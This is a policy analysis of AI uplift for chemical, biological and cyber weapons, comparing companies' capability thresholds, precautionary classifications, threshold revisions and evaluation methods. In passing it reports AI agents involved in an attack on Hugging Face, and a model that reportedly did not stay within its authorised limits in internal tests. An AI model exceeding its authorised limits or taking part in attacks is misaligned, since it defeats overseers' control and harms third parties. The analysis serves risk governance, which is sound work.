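*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that AI companies concentrate on one scenario, a lone terrorist with a virus, and neglect chemical weapons, explosives and non-contagious biological agents. These weapons require different technical steps, so a model that fails a test about viruses might still be useful for a chemical attack. The argument is persuasive even if the ranking of ceilings is right, because the attacks with lower ceilings are the ones that have happened, and several planning scenarios for them involve many times California's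 threshold of 50 casualties.

### More attackers or worse attacks?

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, separated the biological risks of large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, from those of what he called biological design tools. A language model learns mainly from text. It can explain a subject to a beginner, combine information from many sources and point out problems that the user did not know to ask about. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as protein or gene sequences, and helps scientists design new ones.

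Sandbrink argued that language models would mostly let more people do what experts can do already, while design tools would mostly let experts do things that nobody can do yet. His paper sets out the four combinations in a simple grid:

| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | Only a few actors can cause large-scale harm | More people can reach existing capabilities |
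| With design tools | The same few actors could cause worse harm | More people could cause worse harm |

The harm ceiling is the most harm a kind of attack could cause, and the capability ceiling is the worst attack a particular person or group could carry out with the help available. A language model that teaches a beginner raises the beginner's capability ceiling but not the harm ceiling. A design tool that made possible a disease worse than any in nature would raise the harm ceiling.

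Sandbrink based this expectation for biology on evolution. Some scientists think natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing their hosts, since a disease that kills quickly has less time to spread. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they are deadly. A designer would not face the same pressures, so Sandbrink feared pathogens "substantially worse than anything nature might create". But the trade-off is a hypothesis with exceptions, and the fact that evolution did not produce a pathogen does not mean that someone could. Sandbrink called many of the risks speculative and thought terrorism with a designed pathogen unlikely.

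He was also concerned about states. The United States left its biological weapons out of its war plans in the 1960s because they had a short shelf life and might harm its own troops. Iraq never used its own, probably because it doubted they would work and feared retaliation. If AI design tools made such weapons more predictable, governments might find them more attractive, and AI would then affect their intentions as well as their capabilities.

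The distinction works less well outside biology. In 2022 researchers reported that a model built for drug discovery had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours, some of them new. But a new poison has the same limits as an old one, because it cannot multiply. In cyberattacks the two kinds of tool are the same, since software is a form of text. A general model that helps a beginner break into a small company may also help an expert find a flaw no one has seen before.

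### General models that run design tools

Sandbrink expected the two kinds of AI to converge, and by 2026 they had begun to. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews systems in which a general language model plans research, runs specialised software and acts on the results. One of them, CRISPR-GPT, helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Anthropic's Claude has independently designed new proteins that attach to chosen targets, and laboratory tests confirmed that they worked. Users no longer need to know how to operate every design tool, because the general model can do it for them.

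The design tools have also improved. Researchers used two genome models, Evo and Evo 2, to write the complete genomes of the 16 new bacteria-infecting viruses that Bergen cites. Such tools are widely available. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 biological AI tools from 76 countries. The survey examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open source. An AI company can therefore restrict its own general model, but not the open-source design tools that people could combine with it.

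How far this raises the limit on harm is much less clear. Chan and colleagues describe levels of achievement that range from predicting a protein's shape, through designing a working protein and writing a whole genome, to producing a viable organism with dangerous properties. The work on bacterial viruses reached the second-highest level, but it used one of the simplest and best-studied viruses in biology, and the successful designs stayed close to known natural sequences. A pathogen capable of mass destruction would need several further properties at once, and those depend on the human body and human behaviour, which are much harder to test than bacteria in a dish.

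According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has shown an AI system designing a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) likewise knew of no credible claim that AI had suggested a previously unknown route to biological weapons. This absence is only modestly reassuring, because responsible scientists would not attempt the experiment and a state that did would not publish it.

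The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore still supports Sandbrink's distinction between two effects, but no longer supports using it to sort products. A policymaker can't assume that a chatbot only widens the pool of attackers, because the chatbot may be running the design tool. The effect also depends on the user. Chan and colleagues expect people acting alone to gain mainly information and troubleshooting, and still to struggle with the physical work. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment. States gain least relative to what they already have, yet a small improvement in a well-equipped state laboratory could matter more than a large improvement for an amateur working at home.

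A design for a more harmful agent can kill people only if someone produces the agent and carries out an attack with it. Both of Sandbrink's effects therefore depend on the practical steps that follow the computer work.

### Why the chance of success is a product

An attacker usually has to get through several stages, and failing at any one stops the attack. The chance of passing all of them is the product of the chances of passing each. Anterola and colleagues model cyberattacks the same way, multiplying the chances of passing each stage given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones.

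Take an imaginary project with four stages. The first is information, meaning that the attackers learn what they need to do. The other three are practical, and it does not matter here what they consist of. Suppose the chances are 50%, 10%, 10% and 20%:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now give the attackers an AI model that supplies perfect information and nothing else. The first factor rises to 1:

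1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2%

The chance of success doubles, but 998 out of 1,000 attempts still fail. Better information cannot raise the chance further, however good the model becomes, because a factor of 0.5 can at most double. A practical factor of 0.1 could rise tenfold, so the hardest stages offer the most room for improvement.

Suppose finally that the model also coaches the attackers through the practical work and raises each of those three chances by half:

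1 × 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.00675, or 0.675%

With AI, success is almost seven times as likely as without it. No stage has become easy, and an evaluator who tested only one practical stage would find that the chance of success there rose by just five or ten percentage points. Modest help at every stage can therefore raise the overall chance of success more than perfect help at one stage.

All the numbers are invented, so they illustrate the argument but don't measure the risk. The best-known real record, the Maryland database, gives only a rough idea of one stage. Of its 566 events, 293 never reached use because someone discovered the plot or it was still at an early stage. The other 273 count as successful only because the attackers used an agent, and hardly any caused mass casualties.

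Bajema and Zarka make the bottleneck argument qualitatively. They stress that someone who has obtained dangerous material must still deliver it and keep control of it, and that AI leaves many of these problems intact. Their heading for biological weapons is "New Efficiencies, Old Hurdles".

A group that fails at a late stage often still carries out a smaller attack. Aum Shinrikyo made and used a nerve agent but killed far fewer people than it wanted to, causing mass disruption instead. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives the chance that the whole plan succeeds, which can be low even when a frightening and expensive failure is likely. If AI helps more groups get halfway, mass disruption could become more common long before mass destruction does.

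### Objections to the bottleneck argument

The multiplication assumes that each stage can be done only one way. Attackers who have two independent methods for a stage need only one of them to work. If each method has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. With two such methods at each practical stage and perfect information, the imaginary project's chance of success rises from 0.2% to about 1.3%. An AI model with knowledge of many fields might be good at suggesting alternative methods, so information alone can improve the chance of success at the practical stages.

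Attackers may also be able to try again. If they could attempt each practical stage ten times, and every attempt were independent, the same project would succeed about 38% of the time. That figure is surely too high, because people who lack a skill tend to keep failing for the same reason, and each attempt costs money and risks discovery. Still, the low product depends heavily on the assumption that attackers get only one try at each stage. A good adviser could also improve their chances by explaining why an attempt failed, so that they do something different on the next one.

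The dispute over hands-on coaching arises because much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and rarely write down. Sandbrink separates three kinds. Muscle memory, such as a steady hand with a pipette, is hard for a chatbot to teach. Small adjustments that nobody has recorded are easier, because somebody could put them into words. Knowledge spread across several specialists may be the easiest for a model trained on the literature of every field. The same help might therefore be much more useful at some of the example's three practical stages than at others.

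Researchers disagree about how much today's models would help an attacker. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped more with digital tasks than physical ones, and cite a randomised trial in which models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success in the laboratory. They also cite a later analysis arguing that people overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier and that newer models can accurately guide a user through demanding work with a virus. Accurate guidance is evidence of a model's ability, but whether a beginner could follow it successfully is still an open question.

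Automation could remove some of the handwork. In three experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. Another system, BioMARS, plans routine cell culture and carries it out with two robotic arms about as well as people do. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to affect weapons mostly through machines that link computers to the physical world, such as 3D printers and gene-editing equipment. These machines now do well-defined tasks in well-run laboratories, where a terrorist group is least likely to be working, so they would help an insider or a state sooner.

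Automation might also reduce the number of people a project needs. Sandbrink notes that the Soviet and Iraqi programmes struggled to coordinate large teams in secret. Even if its science is no better, a group of three may be more likely than a group of 50 to last until the project is finished, because it has fewer members who can quarrel, defect or talk to the police.

The chance of passing each stage also depends on the attacker. Suppose one group in ten has experts who pass both 10% stages every time, while the other nine always fail at the first. The average chance of passing the first stage is still 10%, but the chance of passing both is also 10%, ten times the 1% that multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 would give. Averages across all would-be attackers can therefore hide a small number of very dangerous ones. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, already had the training and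 the laboratory. Someone like him would gain little from a chatbot's explanations and might gain more from a tool that extended what an expert can do.

The risk also depends on how many groups try. If 100 independent groups each had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 10%. If better coaching raised each group's chance to 0.675%, that would rise to about 49%. With 1,000 groups at 0.1% each, it would be about 63%, so ten times as many attempts would raise the risk more than the coaching would. AI could encourage more people to try by making the work look achievable, as Sandbrink warned, even if it gave them little real help.

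Additional attempts would probably come from less capable people, who are less likely than average to succeed, and each attempt would give the police another chance to notice a plot. Most people drawn in by a chatbot's confident answers would presumably fail early. But with a weapon that spreads by itself, one success could outweigh all the failures, whereas the harm from each successful dirty bomb or chemical attack would stay within that weapon's limits.

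## How do AI companies word their thresholds, and what happened when they applied them?

Anthropic and OpenAI each set two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold covers models that could help novices with known weapons, which would mainly increase the number of attackers. The upper threshold covers models that could help experts with novel weapons, which could increase the maximum harm from an attack. Google and Meta define their thresholds differently.

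When models came close to these thresholds in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had not shown that any model had crossed one, but they added safeguards because they could not rule it out. In September 2026, OpenAI declared for the first time that a model had reached its top threshold, for cyberattacks, and released the model two days later with restrictions.

### The wording on chemical and biological weapons

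The table compares the thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Threshold | Attacker | Weapon | Baseline for comparison | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower tier | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Chemical or biological, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None stated | Keep protections at least as strong as "ASL-3" |
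| Anthropic, upper tier | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Novel, with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers |
| OpenAI, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Tighten security; add safeguards before release |
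| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or a model working without people | Novel and highly dangerous; for a model working alone, also known biological threats under regulation | None stated | Halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
| Google, tracked level | People with low to medium resources | CBRN attack with significant but not severe harm | No generative AI | Add safeguards and review the remaining risk before release |
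| Google, critical level | People with low to medium resources | CBRN attack with severe harm | No generative AI | The same, plus a safety case and stronger security |
| Meta, first outcome | People with low or moderate skill | Known, medium-impact | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Depends on a separate rating |
| Meta, second and third outcomes | Highly skilled groups | High-impact, either equivalent to known agents or novel | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Depends on a separate rating |

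ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a set of protections that includes automatic filters on dangerous requests, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release.

Meta's separate rating depends on when the danger arises and how much the model contributes to it. Meta rates a model High if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of the listed outcomes. It rates a model Critical if further development alone could do so, or if releasing the model could enable an attack that nobody could otherwise carry out and Meta cannot reduce that risk. A model that helps a novice carry out an attack with a known poison can therefore receive either rating.

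Anthropic and OpenAI each leave a gap between their two tiers. A model that helped only groups like Aum Shinrikyo would fall into that gap, because the group's scientists were not novices and their nerve agent was not novel. In practice, a model that can help trained chemists probably helps beginners too, so the lower tier may apply anyway. Meta covers such groups directly, because its second outcome is a skilled, well-funded group obtaining a weapon as dangerous as known ones.

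Google has no tier for experts or novel weapons. Both of its levels concern people with low to medium resources and differ only in the amount of harm. Google added the lower, "tracked" level in April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Of all these thresholds, that level and Meta's "medium-impact" weapons come closest to covering mass disruption. Neither company attaches a number of deaths or dollars to its term, so outsiders cannot tell whether another Tokyo sarin attack would count.

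### Why the baseline matters

A fixed baseline helps a company notice risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose 5% of would-be attackers would succeed with the tools of 2021, 8% with the best models of 2023 and 12% with a new model. The new model adds seven percentage points relative to 2021, the baseline for OpenAI's lower tier, and four relative to 2023, the baseline for Anthropic's upper tier. If a company compared each model only with the one before it, and each added one point, no single release would look dangerous even as the total risk grew.

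The companies have kept their baselines fixed but allow their responses to depend on competitors. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than that competitor. Google weighs what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to risks other companies have already created, but if that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and an oversight trust must approve the risk report.

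These clauses make sense for a single company, because withholding a model does little good if an attacker can download an equivalent elsewhere. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, which is why OpenAI promises to stay above that standard.

### What a company must do after a model crosses

OpenAI's and Anthropic's upper tiers are worded similarly but have very different consequences. At Critical, OpenAI has to halt development until it has worked out which safeguards would be sufficient. At its upper tier, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider set of requests, and to share threat assessments and proposals with policymakers.

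Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. It says a developer at the upper tier should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get around its safeguards or steal the model. That would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this on its own, because the world could become less safe if a careful company paused while others went ahead.

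Google applies its safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company, so reaching a critical level for weapons or cyberattacks does not by itself interrupt development. It recommends security somewhat above RAND's second level because it thinks the people who would gain most from help with a weapon are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal a model.

Meta has relaxed its response to models that reach its risk thresholds. In its first framework, from February 2025, it planned to stop developing a model rated Critical and not to release one rated High. In the second version, it may continue in both cases once it has reduced the risk. For a model rated Critical, Meta also promises to tighten access only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

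### Missing weapons

| Company | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Both tiers | Both tiers | None | None |
| OpenAI | Both tiers, judged mainly by biological tests | Both tiers | Under study, no threshold | High and Critical |
| Google | Tracked and critical levels | Tracked and critical levels | Tracked and critical levels | One critical level |
| Meta | Known weapons only | Known and novel weapons | None | Three outcomes |

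Leaving out radiological weapons is reasonable in a policy about mass casualties but harder to defend in one about economic damage, because a dirty bomb could be very costly. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about radiological weapons, but it states in its legal compliance document that it builds safeguards "principally" against biological and chemical threats.

OpenAI also uses biological tests to decide whether a model has crossed the joint biological and chemical threshold, because it reasons that biological attacks could be worse. Hersman and Nelson's objection to relying on tests about viruses applies to this approach too.

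The missing cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy is the most surprising gap, because AI has helped hackers far more than it has helped people seeking chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic leaves misuse outside this policy to other rules. The other three companies do set cyber thresholds:

- At OpenAI's High level, a model removes bottlenecks that now limit cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target.
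- At OpenAI's Critical level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal.
- Google's single level covers enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm.
- Meta's three outcomes cover break-ins, the discovery of unknown flaws and mass fraud, each with large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

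Meta's version is the easiest to test in one respect, because its scenario for unknown flaws covers those that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. That gives evaluators something to measure, while "severe" and "high-impact" leave much more to judgement.

### Why Anthropic reworded its upper tier

Until May 2026, a model met Anthropic's upper-tier threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team to develop a novel weapon. Almost any good research assistant significantly helps a team of scientists by summarising papers, writing analysis software and finding mistakes, tasks that take up much of a scientist's week. Read literally, the threshold therefore covered many models already in use, including some that nobody believed had made a new pandemic more likely.

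In version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May, Anthropic changed its threshold from general help to substitution for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to a novel weapon. A model now crosses the threshold if a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists could rely on the model instead for the whole project, from design to use. Anthropic (2026) explains in one sentence of its public policy change log that the new wording should "better track the threat model of concern".

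The new test is clearer about what makes help dangerous. A weapons programme that cannot find the right specialist might never finish, so an AI assistant that fills that role could create new programmes. Faster typing and reading would mostly speed up existing programmes that already employ the specialist.

However, the new wording can miss help that is spread thinly across a project. In the imaginary four-stage project described earlier, a little help at every practical stage raised the chance of success far more than perfect information alone did. A model that gave this kind of help might not replace any specialist, in which case it would stay below Anthropic's threshold. The new wording therefore works well if would-be attackers are all held back by the lack of a single kind of expertise, but less well if they fail for many small reasons.

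### The first precautionary decisions

The main decisions on named models were as follows.

| Date | Model | Threshold at issue | Company's finding | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's lower tier | Could not rule it out | Public, with ASL-3 protections |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High, biological and chemical | No definitive evidence, but treated as High | Public, with added safeguards |
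| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None for cyber | No cyber threshold to apply | Selected partners only |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's cyber levels | High, below Critical | Public, with cyber safeguards |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's upper tier | Not crossed | No upper-tier measures needed |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical, cyber | Crossed | Public, with advanced cyber work restricted |

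Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3. The company had ruled out that any earlier model could significantly help a novice build a weapon. It could no longer rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model could give such help. Part of the evidence was a small trial in which novices who planned with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

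Anthropic still offered the model to the public. The main change for users was the addition of filters for a narrow range of dangerous requests. Anthropic had outlined the design in October 2024 as four layers: different access for different users, filters that work during a conversation, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response when somebody finds a way around the other layers.

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could operate a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High. It trained the model to refuse more requests and kept automatic monitors running on its conversations.

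Both were cases of precautionary classification, in which a company treats a model as over a threshold because the evidence cannot rule that out. OpenAI explains why this happens in its compliance document. Some of its tests can show that a model is below a threshold, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be much help to an attacker. But a good score does not show that the model has crossed it, since answering questions is easier than guiding a person through the actual work. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, and the company can no longer show that they are below the threshold, even though it has no proof yet that they are above it.

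Treating such a model as dangerous is sensible if wrongly restricting it would do less harm than wrongly leaving it unrestricted. An unnecessary filter annoys some biologists, but a model without a necessary filter could help somebody start an epidemic. This approach also lets a company act sooner than if it waited for a long laboratory study.

Classifying models as a precaution also makes the label less informative. Once a company has put one model in the lower tier this way, almost every stronger model will be put there too, however dangerous it is. A model that only slightly concerns evaluators and one that could reliably coach a beginner may both be rated "High". Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a high cyber risk. In February 2026 OpenAI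 treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber, again as a precaution.

Anthropic handled the same difficulty differently for its threshold on automated AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, which gave outsiders more to examine without Anthropic having to classify the model as over the threshold.

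### Similar cyber ability under different policies

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026 and had similar cyber ability. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations, mainly so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its High cyber tier and released it widely with safeguards.

Anthropic was more restrictive than OpenAI, although its written policy did not require this because it had no cyber threshold. OpenAI's policy did have one, and the company followed it by releasing its model with safeguards.

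This comparison does not show which policy is better. Executives can be cautious without a written threshold, and Anthropic's policy expressly allows it to hold a model back for other reasons. But without a written threshold, executives can also change their minds more easily, because outsiders have no standard to check their decisions against. A written threshold gives customers, governments and competitors some idea of what the company will do next time.

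### Mythos 5 and the new wording

On 9 June 2026, two weeks after it reworded its upper tier, Anthropic published a safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5. The company judged that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

These two findings are consistent under the new wording, since a model can greatly help a capable team without replacing its rarest specialist, but they would have been hard to reconcile under the old wording. The revision therefore seems to have changed the result for the next major model Anthropic assessed.

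The result probably changed Anthropic's conduct much less, since crossing the threshold would not have obliged the company to stop development. It mattered more as a public signal, because governments might have reacted to an announcement that a model had reached the upper tier.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still unfinished. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that, after more tests, the company believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

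eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes two of the tests in general terms. In one, the model found unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them to break out of the protected area in which the browser ran. In the other, it combined flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain greater control over the computer. This evidence is stronger than a good score on a quiz, because the model did the thing that the threshold describes, at least under test conditions and with the right tools.

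OpenAI's response was narrower than the halt in development that its 2025 policy prescribes for Critical models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the early evidence about Astra and the July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents connected to OpenAI. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Smaller-scale training continued, partly to check that the new safeguards worked.

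OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt had not yet begun, because in mid-August it had only failed to rule the threshold out. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, four days before it declared that Astra had crossed the threshold. The threshold also does not fully explain the pause, since the attack on Hugging Face would have been a reason to tighten security even without a policy.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had deployed broadly. The public version refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing programs that show how to exploit a flaw. According to eWeek, OpenAI at first limited that work to a group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later. The company also strengthened its monitoring and trained the model to respect restrictions more reliably.

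Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted these limits would block some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies to repair their systems. A hospital that cannot use the best tool to find its own weaknesses may remain exposed to a criminal with a slightly worse one. Limiting access by user and task blocks less legitimate work, but somebody has to decide quickly which users are trustworthy.

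### After Astra

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Version 3.4 of its policy sets no cyber threshold for such a model, so Anthropic and OpenAI still had no common scale for comparing their newest systems.

OpenAI responded more strictly to its next model than it had to Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In internal tests, the model had reportedly not stayed reliably within its authorised limits. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. It also trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

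Capability thresholds now only partly determine whether a model is released. GPT-6 Astra crossed the highest capability threshold in OpenAI's policy, and OpenAI still released it to the public within days. The company held back Astra's successor because of doubts about how that model would behave. A company can put filters between a dangerous ability and a malicious user, but filters are less reassuring if the model itself may ignore instructions.

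### Do companies move the line when a model gets close?

Critics suspect that companies rewrite their thresholds to avoid the consequences of crossing them. The published changes give them some material.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic turned its threshold for AI that can survive and copy itself into a checkpoint for further tests | Looser |
| March 2025 | Anthropic added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Stricter |
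| April 2025 | OpenAI stopped closely tracking persuasion, nuclear and radiological risks | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic separated its own plans from its stricter recommendations for the industry | Looser |
| April 2026 | Google added tracked levels below its critical levels | Stricter |
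| May 2026 | Anthropic replaced "significantly help" with substitution for scarce experts | Looser |

Five of these seven changes made the rules less strict. The list includes only the changes most relevant here. The timing of two of them is uncomfortable. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before first applying it, to Claude Opus 4, and narrowed its upper tier two weeks before publishing its verdict on Mythos 5. The current policy has no separate threshold for state programmes, so the stricter change of March 2025 did not last.

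A company can also weaken a threshold by changing the definition of harm behind it. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks closely, it argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced and noted that the framework's first version had a Critical level for a model persuasive enough to convince almost anyone.

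The companies' best defence is that the early wording was bad. Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, before anyone had much experience of testing models for these dangers, so some of the wording was likely to need changing. Keeping a bad threshold can do harm. If "significantly help" covers every useful research assistant, a company must either put unnecessary safeguards on harmless models or quietly ignore its own rule, and employees who see it do the latter may not take the next rule seriously.

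Anthropic's reason for its change on insiders is also plausible. The company argued that the lower tier concerns large numbers of novices, who are much more likely to misuse a model by getting past its filters than by stealing it, and that a handful of employees with the skill to steal it would not change that risk much. Still, it might have been better if Anthropic had made this argument months earlier.

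Outside critics have also complained about vagueness, which supports the case for revision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted when version 2 appeared in 2025, points out that OpenAI's High threshold does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people with a basic technical background wanted to make a weapon, the threshold could mean that 100 of them would succeed or that all of them would. The critique also objects that the cyber threshold depends on "automating" attacks, although a model could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automated anything.

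According to the same critique, the safeguards were even vaguer than the thresholds. OpenAI promised that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk but did not state how sure of this it had to be. A company that can decide for itself what "sufficiently" means has little need to move its thresholds.

Astra is the best evidence against the most cynical view, that companies will always interpret their thresholds so that no model reaches them. The 2025 critique described the Critical cyber threshold as sounding extremely high, but less than 17 months later OpenAI announced that Astra had reached it. The company could have reinterpreted "many" or "well-protected" to keep Astra at High, but it accepted the Critical label, which brought unwelcome attention and extra duties.

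However, OpenAI was revising the rules for its response at the same time. In its 2025 policy, it had not specified the safeguards for Critical models and expected to update the document before it had such a model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the policy in August, after Astra had come close to the threshold. The new monitoring alone added about 20% in computing overhead, so the company was not simply reducing its own burden. But it was still deciding what a Critical model required when it already knew which model would be affected and how much a delay would cost.

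Google has written a milder form of this flexibility into its framework. It sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level as an early warning. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates, and it may reset the threshold if it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. That is reasonable if the original threshold was too sensitive, but repeated resets could shrink the safety margin even if each one looks justified on its own.

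A threshold revision should raise more suspicion if it comes after the first results for a new model, changes the verdict on that model and reduces what the company has to do. Anthropic's May 2026 revision came shortly before a verdict and seems to have changed it, but it reduced the company's obligations only slightly, and the new wording describes a real bottleneck better than the old wording did. It looks more like a justified but poorly timed correction than an attempt to avoid obligations. Anthropic could have removed much of the doubt by judging Mythos 5 under both wordings and publishing both verdicts.

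Anthropic at least makes such comparisons possible by publishing a marked-up copy of most revisions alongside the new text. Outsiders have less influence over the verdicts, which are made by people whose companies lose money when a release is late. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations that the leadership can reject. At Meta, the chief AI officer or a senior colleague decides.

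Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. It requires their review only when a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information, or when the company's oversight trust asks for it, so crossing either weapons threshold does not alone trigger a review.

The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with disclosing an unusual amount about Astra, including facts against its own interest. But it objects that "Critical" is still OpenAI's threshold, "on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI", and that outsiders cannot tell how it corresponds to another developer's classification. It proposes a public registry of which systems have crossed a significant threshold, the evidence for each classification and the safeguards that apply. Companies could still rewrite their thresholds, but the registry would keep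 their earlier classifications alongside the new ones.

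## How do evaluators find out whether a model has crossed a threshold?

Most capability thresholds describe what a person could do with a model's help, such as making a known weapon after only basic training. Nobody can test that directly, because the test would be an attempted attack. Evaluators use substitutes, ranging from exam questions that a model answers in minutes to an eight-week laboratory trial. The table compares the main kinds.

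| Kind of test | What it measures | What it leaves out | Can a poor result show that a model is below a threshold? | Can a good result show that it is above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | Correct answers to set questions | Whether a person could use the answers | Yes, if evaluators drew out the model's best | No |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' opinion of the model's advice | Whether a novice could get the advice or follow it | Partly | Rarely |
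| Planning study | Quality of written plans, with and without AI | All physical work | Partly | No |
| Laboratory trial | Practical tasks that people finish, with and without AI | Getting materials, and everything after the laboratory | Only with many participants | Yes, for help with laboratory work |
| Simulated network | Steps of a cyberattack that a model completes alone | Defenders who respond | Partly | Yes, for poorly defended networks |

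### Knowledge benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. One of the main benchmarks for biological risk is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments. Virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test therefore measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. Scores from different reports may not be comparable, because developers don't always use the full test. Beam's developers used only the 107 of 279 questions that don't need images.

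In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. Low scores used to reassure evaluators that a model had not crossed a threshold. o3's high score removes that reassurance, but does not show that o3 crossed one. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), an essay from a non-profit that tests AI systems, explains that companies can no longer use benchmarks to rule out that a model could seriously help an attacker, because models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. Its author, Luca Righetti, helped to run the laboratory trial described below.

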